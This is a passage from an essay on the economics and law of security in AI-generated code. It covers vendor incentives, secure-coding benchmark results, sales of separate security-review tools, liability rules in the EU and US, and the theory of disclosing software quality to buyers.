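The first two terms are income. Customers pay 1 for each unit of function and *q* for each unit of security, where *q* is 0 if they can't see security and 1 if they see it as well as they see function. The remaining terms are costs, and the squares make each further unit of effort more expensive than the last. *k* measures how far the two kinds of work compete. It is positive if security work makes function more expensive to improve, perhaps because both need the same engineers, and negative if work on one helps the other.

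The vendor adds effort of each kind until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives 1 = f + ks and q = s + kf. Where both efforts are positive, the solution for security is:

s = (q − k)/(1 − k²)

| *k* | *q* | Effort on function | Effort on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 or less | 1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.21 |

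If security work competes with capability work, a vendor can abandon security even though customers would pay something for it. If the two help each other, the vendor does some security work even when customers see none of it, but only a sixth as much as it would if they saw all of it.

Stronger competition on benchmarks amounts to a higher reward for function. If that reward rises from 1 to 1.5 when *k* is 0.5 and *q* is 1, security effort halves to 0.33. But if *k* is −0.2 and *q* is 0, the same change raises security effort from 0.21 to 0.31. Whether pursuing better benchmark scores harms security therefore depends on whether function and security compete.

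### Asking for security and training for it

Experiments with prompts suggest that competing on capability benchmarks does make AI vendors neglect security. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a list of the classes of flaw in their SusVibes benchmark and asked it to choose the ones relevant to each task, then write the code with those risks in mind. Compared with a general reminder about security, this lowered the functional pass rate from 57.0% to 50.0% and raised the secure pass rate from 11.8% to 14.5%. On 186 tasks, that is 13 fewer working solutions and five more secure ones. The change is worthwhile only if a working feature's security is worth more than 2.6 times as much to a customer as the feature itself.

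Naming the correct class of flaw reduced functionality much less. It produced three fewer working solutions and six more secure ones, which is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.5. Much of the loss when the agent chose the classes itself may therefore have come from guarding against the wrong risks. It chose an average of 7.2 classes per task when only about 1.1 applied, and often still missed the right one. The experiment tested only one agent, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

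Training can have the opposite effect. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). On tasks where both wrote working code, Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for security risks that the request didn't mention. The researchers, some of them at Microsoft, then trained Qwen on 1,648 examples. Most showed an agent writing features, but 95 showed it working out the security requirements before coding and 110 showed it writing security tests.

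Training then continued in two ways. One version used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Working code earned 0.5, or 1 if it also passed the security tests. In the other version, the model learned to behave the same way without a hint as it did with a hint about the flaw to avoid.

The functional pass rate on SusVibes rose by up to 13.6 percentage points. The model improved by up to 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary software repairs with no security tests. The secure pass rate on BaxBench's web applications rose by up to 6.9 points.

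Both results can be true because prompting and training change different things. A prompt directs a trained model's attention without giving it new skills, so more attention to security may come at the expense of the feature. Training can improve skills that help with both. An agent that has learned to check what could go wrong with a visitor's input may also catch ordinary bugs. So *k* can be positive when a user changes the prompt and negative when a vendor changes the training.

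However, a vendor would want to compare security training with other uses of the same money. Wang and colleagues compared their trained models with the original Qwen, not with a Qwen that had received an equal amount of training aimed only at making code work. Their training examples came from GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M2.7, two stronger models, so Qwen may have become a better programmer partly by imitating them. The experiment is good evidence that security training needn't make a model worse at writing working code, but it doesn't establish that a vendor chasing benchmark scores would choose such training.

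Some improvements made for other reasons also make generated code more secure. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports security pass rates of 70 to 72% for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with an average of 55% for all models. Veracode thinks this reasoning may act like an internal code review.

Google's models show that a large gain in function doesn't always make working code safer. In the SWE-agent harness, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all the tested models had solved, Zhao and colleagues found that only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model. This comparison rests on a small number of tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 of the 186 in any harness.

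### What vendors publish

Vendors probably publish results on the benchmarks they expect customers to compare. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists results on 14 benchmarks. Two measure coding, two (CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery) cover cybersecurity, and others cover subjects such as robotics, protein design and reading charts. None measures whether the code the model writes is secure.

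Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements that are easy to appreciate, such as software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have done and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. The cybersecurity scores are for Mythos 5.2 rather than Fable 5.2. Mythos is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply for access to it.

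System cards, the technical reports that vendors publish with new models, go into more detail about security, but much of that detail concerns attacks. Anthropic's cyber evaluations for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. After Fable 5's release in June, Compagna (2026) observed that Anthropic's headline cyber evaluations mostly measured offence.

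Vendors need these tests because they have to know how much a model could help an attacker before they can decide what safeguards it needs. But a high score doesn't mean that the model will write code that checks who owns an invoice. A buyer could easily confuse skill at attacking software with skill at writing secure code, because public rankings use the word "security" for both. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, for instance, ranks agents on 257 offensive challenges.

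The gap in Anthropic's table is weak evidence of neglect. The company may test secure coding without publishing the results, and other vendors may publish more. Anthropic may also think the results would look bad. When it released Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 had led Endor Labs' Agent Security League for two months, but to advertise that first place, Anthropic would have had to mention a secure pass rate of about 37%. Even a vendor that leads on security may therefore prefer to compete on something else.

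Vendors disclose little in other areas too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 AI agents and finds that most of their developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Safety in the Index covers far more than secure code, so vendors may be generally reluctant to discuss tests that are unflattering or costly.

More disclosure would change buyers' choices only if the most capable agent were not also the most secure. That was the case in April 2026, when Endor Labs published the League's first ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor had the highest functional pass rate, at 84.4%, but a secure pass rate of only 7.8%. GPT-5.4 in Codex had a functional pass rate of 62.6% and a secure pass rate of 17.3%, more than twice as high as Claude's. By September, Fable 5.1 led on both measures, so buyers who looked only at function would have chosen the most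 secure agent anyway.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Pass@k* that adding a security check did not change the ranking of three agents. This is weak evidence about the market because two of the agents used the same model. The check also looked for only seven risky patterns, and code containing one of them could still pass.

### Rising scores

Agents have become more secure even though vendors seldom advertise security. According to Compagna, the secure pass rate in Claude Code rose from 19.6% for Fable 5 to 37.4% for Fable 5.1, released about three months later. The functional pass rate rose from 60.3% to 87.2%.

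Part of the security gain came from the improvement in function, since only working code can count as secure. About 32.5% of Fable 5's working solutions were secure. If that share had stayed the same, Fable 5.1's secure pass rate would have been 28.3%. Roughly half of the 17.8-point gain therefore came from writing more code that worked, and the other half from a larger share of working code being secure. The model predicts this pattern when *k* is negative, but the pattern is also consistent with a vendor that worked on security deliberately.

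The next release, Fable 5.2, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding benchmarks in Anthropic's table, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Endor Labs found that it was also 72% cheaper to run on the League's tasks and that the median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to 1.9. Customers notice such gains immediately. Fable 5.2's secure pass rate, however, stayed level with Fable 5.1's, although some of the solutions the League disqualified may have been secure.

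Customers may also give vendors little credit for partial progress. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates the costs of Fable 5.1's run in the League. The run cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure, or about $10 for each secure one. But a customer without the League's hidden tests can't tell which 67 are secure and has to review all 156, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour.

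Haynes works for Endor Labs, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the company's interest in the result. The secure share of working solutions rose from about 30% to 42% in one model generation at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A careful customer now has fewer repairs to make but still has to read every solution. A customer who reviews nothing is safer than before but doesn't notice. Vendors might get a much larger reward if agents became reliable enough for customers to stop reviewing some kinds of code, but agents are still far from that reliable.

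### Selling security review separately

Some vendors also offer tools for finding the flaws that coding agents leave behind. Anthropic added a security-review command to Claude Code in August 2025, and that October OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. These tools are evidence that vendors see some demand for security, but they could also give vendors a reason not to make ordinary output safer.

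Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and 200 of them buy a security review for $30 a month. Each review costs the vendor $5 a month to provide, so it makes a profit of $5,000 a month from reviews. Building the same protection into the coding agent would cost $2 a month per customer, and nobody would need the separate review any more. To keep the same profit, the vendor would have to charge every customer $7 more a month, compared with $2 if it had never sold reviews.

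The 800 customers who don't buy the review may include those who need it most. Founders who don't know that their invoice page could leak records have no reason to pay for the review. The NCSC's complaint about software companies that charge extra for multi-factor authentication applies here too.

A rival with no review business to protect could counter this incentive by building the protection in and winning customers, provided they could tell that it had. Work on a review product may also make built-in security cheaper, since the same tests can help train the next model. Some customers, such as someone building a holiday planner that holds no personal data, may be better off not paying for protection. It is therefore hard to predict whether a vendor with a review product will supply more security or less, and there is no public evidence that any vendor has held security back to sell reviews.

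Pricing also affects whether vendors make agents review their own code by default. Anthropic charges developers for Fable 5.2 by the token, a small unit of text, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A default review would use more tokens, and the vendor would be paid for them. But customers would see a slower agent and a larger bill, and they wouldn't see the flaws it had avoided. A vendor that wanted to look good in comparisons of speed and price would therefore be inclined to make the review optional.

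Safeguards against misuse may also make it harder for some developers to secure their code. Fable 5.2 passes many cybersecurity questions to less capable models, though Anthropic lets security teams apply for advanced capabilities. This makes it harder for attackers to use the best model, but a small seller who writes an application with Fable may also get a weaker model's help when checking it for flaws.

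### Low investment or a hard problem

AI models may score low on security because vendors have not tried very hard, or because writing secure code is difficult even for vendors that do try. Veracode gives both explanations, arguing that companies compete on "time to working code" and that models struggle to follow a piece of data through many lines and files. Endor Labs points to training, where broken code fails a test at once and gives the model something to learn from, but vulnerable code that works produces no error until someone attacks it.

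One of the League's tasks, taken from the Vyper compiler, shows how small the difference between secure and insecure code can be. When a program copies a list onto itself, the compiled code has to copy the items before it records the new length. Haynes notes that if these steps are reversed, every functional test still passes, but an attacker can write data outside the list. Fable 5.1 got the order right after reading much of the compiler. According to Compagna, the task took it almost 24 minutes and cost $11, over three times its average.

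Haynes argues that security is a hard problem in itself. As evidence, he notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra produce secure code at nearly identical rates, even though different companies developed them. But companies that face the same incentives could also get similar results by investing equally little in security.

Veracode found that models avoided the tested security flaw in 62% of Python tasks but only 29% of Java tasks, and suspects that the models learned from old, insecure Java code. Vendors have no obvious reason to care less about security in Java, so incentives alone don't explain the gap. However, a vendor that invested more in security could look for better Java examples to train on.

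A more direct test would be to try harder and measure the result. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale, using eight graphics processors. On new web applications, their reinforcement-learning version raised the secure pass rate from 18.5% to 33.9%. For features in existing projects, their best version raised it only from 13.3% to 15.3%. During training, about 30% of the model's attempts at web applications earned the full reward, compared with 15% for existing projects, so it had fewer successes to learn from on those harder tasks.

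This suggests that low investment explains more of the problem in simple web applications, while difficulty explains more of it in large projects. Training still sometimes had a clear effect in large projects. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw that were not in the training data, training with hints raised the number of secure solutions from 6 to 15. The model was small and started well behind the best agents, so the same training may do less for a model that already plans and tests for security.

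Researchers could also repeat the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues told the model which class of flaw to avoid. Claude 4 Sonnet still failed most tasks with that help, which points to a lack of skill. Newer agents may differ, since those that Sun and colleagues tested could identify about 70% of their own flaws when asked. If naming the flaw raised Fable 5.2's secure pass rate from 37% to, say, 80%, the model would already have the skill and would mainly need to use it unprompted. A vendor could then make its code much more secure by adding a default security review. If the rate hardly changed, better security would require better models or training.

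Changing the harness is another inexpensive test. Endor Labs reported that Fable 5 had a higher secure pass rate in Cursor than in Claude Code, along with a functional pass rate nearly 13 points higher. Some of that gain may come from fewer timeouts, but the gain still means the model's skill was not the only limit on its score.

Vendors could provide the best evidence by training copies of a model with different amounts of security work and publishing the results. If a small increase in spending greatly improved security, low investment would be the better explanation for insecure code. If even a large increase achieved little, the problem would be mostly technical. Vendors would also have to publish what they spend now, because they may already use the techniques that prove cheap and effective.

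## Liability for insecure software

Legal liability makes one party pay for another's loss. If a court orders the founders of the booking system to compensate patients for a leak, the founders bear a loss that the patients would otherwise have borne, so the founders' internalised share rises. In the earlier spending model, raising a seller's share from 0.1 to 1 increased its security spending from nothing to $46,000 and cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 2%. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability for AI agents partly so that reckless firms don't outcompete careful ones.

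The law seldom raises the seller's share of the losses to 1, because victims have to discover the breach, trace it to the seller and win their case. If they recover only a quarter of their losses, a seller that bears no other cost has a share of 0.25 and spends about $18,000.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a seller pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for harm caused by a defect, however careful it was. If courts set the required care at $46,000, the amount that minimises total costs in the model, a seller that can pay for any breach will spend that much under either rule. That leaves a 2% chance of a $1 million breach, an expected loss of $20,000, which victims bear under negligence and the seller bears under strict liability.

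That difference affects how many products sellers launch. A product that earns $50,000 before security costs is worth launching under negligence, but not under strict liability, where security and expected compensation cost the seller $66,000. If customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, launching the product leaves society $16,000 worse off, so strict liability gives the better result. The difference matters more when coding agents make it cheap to launch products of little value.

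Negligence also requires courts to decide how much care is enough. Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Jim Dempsey, who divides flaws into those a seller should have found, those it couldn't reasonably have found, and those in between. He argues that existing frameworks for secure development are too vague to settle liability. The booking system's missing check is probably a flaw the seller should have found, since a tester with two patient accounts would notice it. As AI review makes other flaws easier to find, more of them will count as flaws a seller should have found.

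DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign of consensus in the literature it sampled on whether negligence or product liability better suits software.

Both rules work badly on sellers who can't pay damages, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. The next table applies this limit to the spending model, assuming that a breach costs $1 million and that negligence law requires the seller to spend $46,000 on care.

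| Most the seller can lose | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| $500,000 | $32,000 | $46,000 |
| $1 million | $46,000 | $46,000 |

A seller with $500,000 to lose takes more care under negligence because spending $46,000 on security frees it from liability. If it spent less, its security spending and expected compensation would total at least $52,000. But founders with only $50,000 to lose face an expected cost of $10,000 if they do nothing, so they have no financial reason to spend $46,000 under either rule.

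### Who could have prevented the leak most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. eWeek's *Security* applies this reasoning to software, arguing that vendors should bear most of the burden because writing secure code costs less than cleaning up thousands of systems later.

Either the founders or the company that supplied their coding agent could count as the booking system's vendor. Patients could do nothing to secure the system, but clinics could pay for outside tests. If a test cost £1,500, twenty clinics would spend £30,000 to learn what the founders could learn from a single test. The AI vendor could train its agent to add ownership checks by default, which would cost £10 per application if the training cost £2 million and improved 200,000 applications.

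The AI vendor can probably prevent a flaw this common at the lowest cost, but it doesn't know who should see which data. In some products, a parent should see a child's invoices or an accountant should see everyone's. The founders know these rules or can ask the clinics. The cheapest arrangement may therefore be for the agent to restrict access by default and for the founders to specify exceptions. The clinic can prevent other losses at the lowest cost, such as those from a receptionist who shares a password.

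Schneier on Security's *Information Security and Externalities* lists the software company, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the network's owner as parties to a typical attack, and argues that neither the software company, the attacker nor the owner should bear all the liability. The security expert Daniel Geer, by contrast, thinks users should bear the costs of the insecure code they use, according to The New Republic. His position makes more sense for a bank that can inspect its software, or a firm that builds its own, than for a clinic. It makes no sense for the clinic's patients, who had no say in which software it used.

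### Liability for AI developers or for operators

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models how to divide liability between the developer of an AI system and its operator, the person who decides whether to act on its output. The model covers AI errors in general. For software, the developer is the AI vendor and the operator is the software seller.

The operator chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one, such as releasing the agent's code. The risky action earns *V*, but with probability *q* it causes third parties a harm *H* that is larger than *V*. The AI system advises on whether to take the risk. With probability *p* its advice is reliable, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay *k* for a check that detects unreliable advice with probability *m*. The developer can spend money to raise *p* above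 a baseline, but the operator can't see whether it has done so.

If the operator is liable, it takes the whole harm into account and checks whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because operators won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but operators may check too little because the developer will pay for the harm. Operator liability can be the better choice only if it leads operators to check when they otherwise wouldn't, because it gives up the developer's investment.

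The best rule also depends on how good the technology already is. De Chiara and colleagues plot one case with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8, *k* = 0.2 and a reputational loss of 4 for the operator if harm occurs. With those values, a liable operator ignores the AI system if *p* is below about 0.14, checks its advice if *p* is between 0.14 and 0.89, and trusts it without checking if *p* is higher. Total benefit is higher under operator liability when the baseline is between 0.14 and about 0.65, and higher under developer liability when the baseline is above 0.65.

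These thresholds come from invented values, so they can't be compared directly with real agents' test scores. But the best agents fail the security tests on most of the hard tasks in the Agent Security League, which suggests that sellers' checks remain valuable. Operator liability would encourage a professional software company to check more. It would have less effect on founders who don't know what to look for, and the model's condition for operator liability probably isn't met in their case.

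De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule that makes the operator liable unless it checked the output, in which case the developer is liable. The founders could shift liability to the AI vendor by proving they had reviewed the code. This gives both parties a reason to take care, but operators may check too much, or check only to escape liability. If courts can't verify what a review found, the founders could ignore a warning and still use the review as their defence.

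In the model, operator liability alone would give the best result if operators could see how accurate the AI system was, because developers could then charge more for better accuracy. A trusted public test of agents' security could therefore reduce the need to make AI vendors liable.

The model assumes both parties can pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which found that making manufacturers pay whatever users can't may be desirable. Under that rule, if the founders could cover $50,000 of a $1 million loss, the AI vendor would owe the other $950,000.

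Making AI vendors liable for insecure code could also lead them to withdraw from risky markets. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that contained small amounts of DuPont's Teflon. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, and several large companies stopped supplying materials for implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that innovation in implants had fallen. AI vendors might similarly refuse to serve customers who handle medical records, or charge them much more. Some refusals would be useful, since they would keep customers from storing treatment records in unreviewed software that could leak them.

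### Patching costs, standards and safe harbours

A law can also make sellers responsible for something other than the whole loss. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, study different liability policies for software used on networks. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* defines three:

- Loss liability makes the seller compensate users, fully or partly, for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists.
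- Patch liability makes the seller pay users' patching costs if someone discovers the flaw before attackers exploit it.
- Security standards require a certain level of security during development.

In the earlier example of a program installed by 200 clinics, the seller gained £6,000 by releasing it a month early. If installing a patch costs each clinic £40 in staff time, patch liability could cost the seller up to £8,000, which would make waiting the better choice. Clinics would also have less reason to delay patching. Loss liability in this form would not cover attacks on clinics that had a patch but hadn't installed it. Patch liability would make little difference to hosted products such as the founders' booking system, because the seller already installs the patches.

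Standards can constrain sellers who couldn't pay for a breach, if someone enforces them before an attack. They can also make liability more predictable. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Dempsey thinks deciding cases one by one would be too slow, and that others favour clear rules about what to do and what to avoid. A safe harbour rule protects a seller from some or all liability if the seller followed a specified standard.

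A safe harbour that sets the same standard for every seller can improve security at small firms but weaken it at large ones. Suppose sellers are strictly liable unless they do $8,000 worth of security work. Founders with $50,000 to lose would do the work, because ignoring security has an expected cost of $10,000. Their chance of a breach would fall from 20% to 13%. But a large company that would otherwise have spent $46,000 would also stop at $8,000, and its chance of a breach would rise from 2% to 13%. A safe harbour could avoid this by requiring more of larger sellers, or of those whose products hold sensitive data.

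Coding agents will also make standards go out of date faster. A seller could meet a requirement for a yearly penetration test while changing the product every day. If the standard instead required automated review after each change, someone would have to keep updating the list of acceptable tools.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has extended strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An older product can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

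If the booking system were sold in the EU, the founders would count as its manufacturer even though an agent wrote the code, because the definition includes anyone who has a product made or sells it under their own name. AI vendors are manufacturers of their AI systems, but it is less clear whether a vendor is also liable for a flaw in an application that its agent wrote. The maker of a defective component can be liable, but under the directive "mere source code" is information, not a product. Courts may have to decide whether generated code is a component.

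A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vulnerability can make it defective, and warning users doesn't by itself make it safe. The seller can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. It can't exclude or cap its liability to the injured person by contract, so the exclusions and caps in AI vendors' standard contracts would not defeat a valid claim. An AI vendor that paid such a claim might still try to recover the money from the founders through an indemnity clause.

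Sellers are normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, but they can be if it results from missing security updates that were within their control. The directive doesn't itself require sellers to provide updates. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update.

The directive would still not cover the leak of patients' invoices. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of harm. The next table applies the directive's rules to possible attacks on the booking system.

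| Result of the attack | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A stranger reads a patient's invoice | No, a breach of privacy alone doesn't count |
| A fraudster uses the data to take a patient's money | No, purely financial loss doesn't count |
| An attacker deletes the clinic's records | No, the data are for professional use |
| Malware from the site destroys a patient's family photos | Yes, unless the patient can restore them at no cost |
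| A patient suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| An attacker alters an exercise plan and a patient is injured | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |

Victims of leaks can still claim under other laws, including the EU's data protection rules, which the directive leaves unchanged. The exclusion of purely financial loss also affects people who let AI agents handle their money. JPMorgan Chase, for example, warned in October 2026 that customers who share their login details with an agent will bear any resulting losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026).

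Claimants still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. This is hard when a stolen password could also explain the breach, but the EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the seller to disclose evidence such as server logs, and it must presume a defect if the seller refuses. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm. Some of those rules may come from the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. When a case is too complex for the claimant to prove fully, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely, though the seller can contest this.

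Sellers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states can restrict this defence. The founders' own knowledge is irrelevant. Better AI review will therefore narrow the defence, even for sellers who never use such review.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such a component into its product is liable for the component's defects. If a free library causes harm in the booking system, the founders therefore have to pay rather than the volunteers who maintain the library, even if the founders' agent chose it without telling them. This puts the loss on a party that earns money from the software and can replace the component.

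Small sellers get little special treatment. A small software company that supplies a component to a larger manufacturer can contract with the manufacturer not to seek repayment from it, but this doesn't limit the injured person's rights. If a liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but it doesn't have to create one. A patient injured by an insolvent company's software could therefore win in court but receive no compensation.

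Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, and it takes effect on that date (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's state governments, noted the cost to manufacturers, especially makers of components. The Federation of German Industries went further, objecting that the law removes limits on liability, invites abusive lawsuits and threatens innovation, according to the parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026).

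Nobody can yet measure those effects, because courts have not decided any cases under the new rules. The directive covers a narrow list of losses, so it is unlikely to lead to many claims over ordinary data leaks, and it will probably do more to improve software that can injure people than software that only stores their data.

### Liability in the United States

US law offers victims of insecure software fewer routes to compensation. Disclaimers in software contracts can leave a buyer such as the clinic with little basis for a claim. Lawfare's *Bad Code* discusses court decisions that interpret software licences against users.

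The patients accepted no terms from the founders, but the economic loss rule may still block their claims. Under this rule, people who suffer only financial harm, without injury or property damage, generally can't recover it by suing for negligence or a defective product. Courts developed the rule partly to leave such losses to contracts, which doesn't help people who have no contract. States differ in their exceptions, and some data-breach victims do win compensation or settle. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004), which opposed wider liability, argued that software developers were already responsible for flaws in their products and that lawsuits don't always lead to better ones.

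Regulators can act when a seller makes false claims about security. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras, alleging that it had advertised its products as secure while leaving well-known flaws in them. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments. Such cases discourage assurances like the one Lovable gave its users in 2025. But a seller can avoid this risk by promising less instead of improving its product.

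In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to make software companies liable when they failed to take reasonable precautions. It would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and included a safe harbour for those that developed software securely. Congress passed no such law before the administration left office in January 2025. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a narrower bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims against AI developers in federal court.

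California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The founders therefore couldn't use the defence that the agent had left out the check on its own. But the law doesn't create a new right to compensation, so a patient who had lost only money would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

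## Disclosure of vulnerabilities, test results and AI authorship

Liability makes sellers pay after an attack, but disclosure could help earlier by giving the clinic the information it needs to choose a secure booking system and pay more for it. Disclosure may not require a law because, according to a well-known argument in economics, sellers of good products will reveal their quality voluntarily.

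### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument independently in 1981. According to Hotz and Xiao, it suggests that worries about uninformed consumers are misplaced.

When sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers' suspicion of silence can lead almost all of them to disclose, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five booking systems are worth 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 to a clinic, depending on how secure they are. Each seller has a report stating the true value, which it can show or withhold but not alter. If nobody shows a report, clinics pay the average, 100. The best seller can get 130 by showing its report, so it does. Clinics then know that the silent sellers have the other four systems, and pay them the average of those, 92.5. The sellers of the systems worth 100 and 115 can now get more by showing their reports, so they do. If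 the last two stayed silent, they would get 77.5 each, so the seller of the system worth 85 shows its report too. Only the worst seller stays silent, and clinics can infer that its system is worth 70.

The argument holds only if sellers know the quality of their own products, buyers can check what sellers show them, disclosure costs little, and buyers treat silence as bad news. Cost is probably the smallest obstacle for software, since AI has made reviews cheap. If showing a report cost 20, the two best sellers in the example would still show one, but the other three would stay silent and sell for 85.

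Sellers' ignorance is a bigger obstacle. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers models by Dye (1985) and by Jung and Kwon (1988) in which sellers may have no information to disclose, so silence can mean that a seller never checked. In the earlier market, half of the products are secure and worth 130, and half are insecure and worth 70. If a random 20% of sellers have had a review and only those with good results show them, the silent products are worth about 97 on average. A seller who hides a bad result therefore gets 97 instead of 70. If 90% of sellers had had a review, silence would be much more likely to mean a bad result, and the price of silent products would fall to about 75.

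If buyers could check sellers' claims, some of this ignorance would disappear, because sellers would profit from having their code reviewed. When products sold without any disclosure fetch 97, a review has an even chance of raising a seller's price to 130, so it is worth about 17 on average. In the earlier example it cost only 5. But a clinic that suspects the founders of showing only the best of several reports will pay less for a product with a clean one, perhaps too little to make even a cheap review worth buying. The lack of checkable claims is the most damaging failure because it also removes sellers' reason to find out whether their code is secure.

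Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete even when sellers know their quality and buyers can verify it. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes a study by Luca and Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while fairly good ones did to stand out from worse ones. A famous software company may likewise say nothing about its tests because buyers already trust it, and this makes silence harder to interpret. Hotz and Xiao add that disclosure can intensify price competition, so even a seller of a good product may prefer that buyers know less.

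Compulsory disclosure can change buyers' behaviour. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurants' sales became more sensitive to hygiene after Los Angeles County made them post their hygiene grades in the late 1990s. This suggests that restaurants had not already been revealing their quality voluntarily.

### What four disclosures would tell a buyer

Buyers can use a record of exploited vulnerabilities to see which weaknesses attackers have used. A clean record means little for a product with 20 customers, because few attackers may have tried it and its makers may not notice a theft. The dates of exploits and fixes are more informative than the total number of exploits, because a seller that fixed an exploited flaw in two days has given buyers some evidence of how it will handle the next one.

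A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the ready-made components in a product. When researchers announce a flaw in a component such as Log4j, anyone with the list can check whether the product contains that component. This is especially useful for software whose owners don't know which components their agent chose. The list has to include components nested inside other components. It does not cover the code that the agent wrote itself, so even a perfect SBOM for the booking system would not reveal the missing check on invoices.

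Security test results come closest to what the clinic wants to know. A useful disclosure would name the version tested, the tester and the kinds of flaw the tester looked for, and would list every test the seller had commissioned. For the booking system, the most valuable detail would be whether a tester had logged in as one patient and tried to open another's invoice. The seller could say that the product had "passed a penetration test" without disclosing this.

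Telling buyers that an agent wrote the code helps them much less. Most professional developers use coding agents, so most sellers would have to make the same declaration. Nobody has established whether agents or people write safer code for the same task.

Even if agents were known to make more mistakes than programmers, knowing who wrote the code could mislead buyers. Suppose an agent leaves a flaw in 30% of features and a careless programmer leaves one in 20%. If an expert reviews the agent's code and catches four-fifths of the flaws, while nobody reviews the programmer's, undetected flaws remain in 6% of the agent's features and 20% of the programmer's.

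| How the seller made the software | Features with a flaw |
|---|---|
| Agent, careful review | 6% |
| Careless programmer, no review | 20% |
| Agent, reviewer who catches a tenth of flaws | 27% |

A buyer who avoids AI-generated code would choose the programmer's product over the carefully reviewed AI-generated one, even though the programmer's product has more than three times as many flaws. Disclosing that a person reviewed the code would help, but it wouldn't distinguish the careful review from the superficial one. Buyers also can't verify from the finished program who wrote the code or whether a person reviewed it. Disclosing what a reviewer checked and what a later test found is more useful than disclosing who wrote the code.

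Sellers can use records of authorship internally. If researchers discover that one version of an agent often omits ownership checks, a seller who knows which files that version wrote can inspect those first. Insurers may want such records too.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

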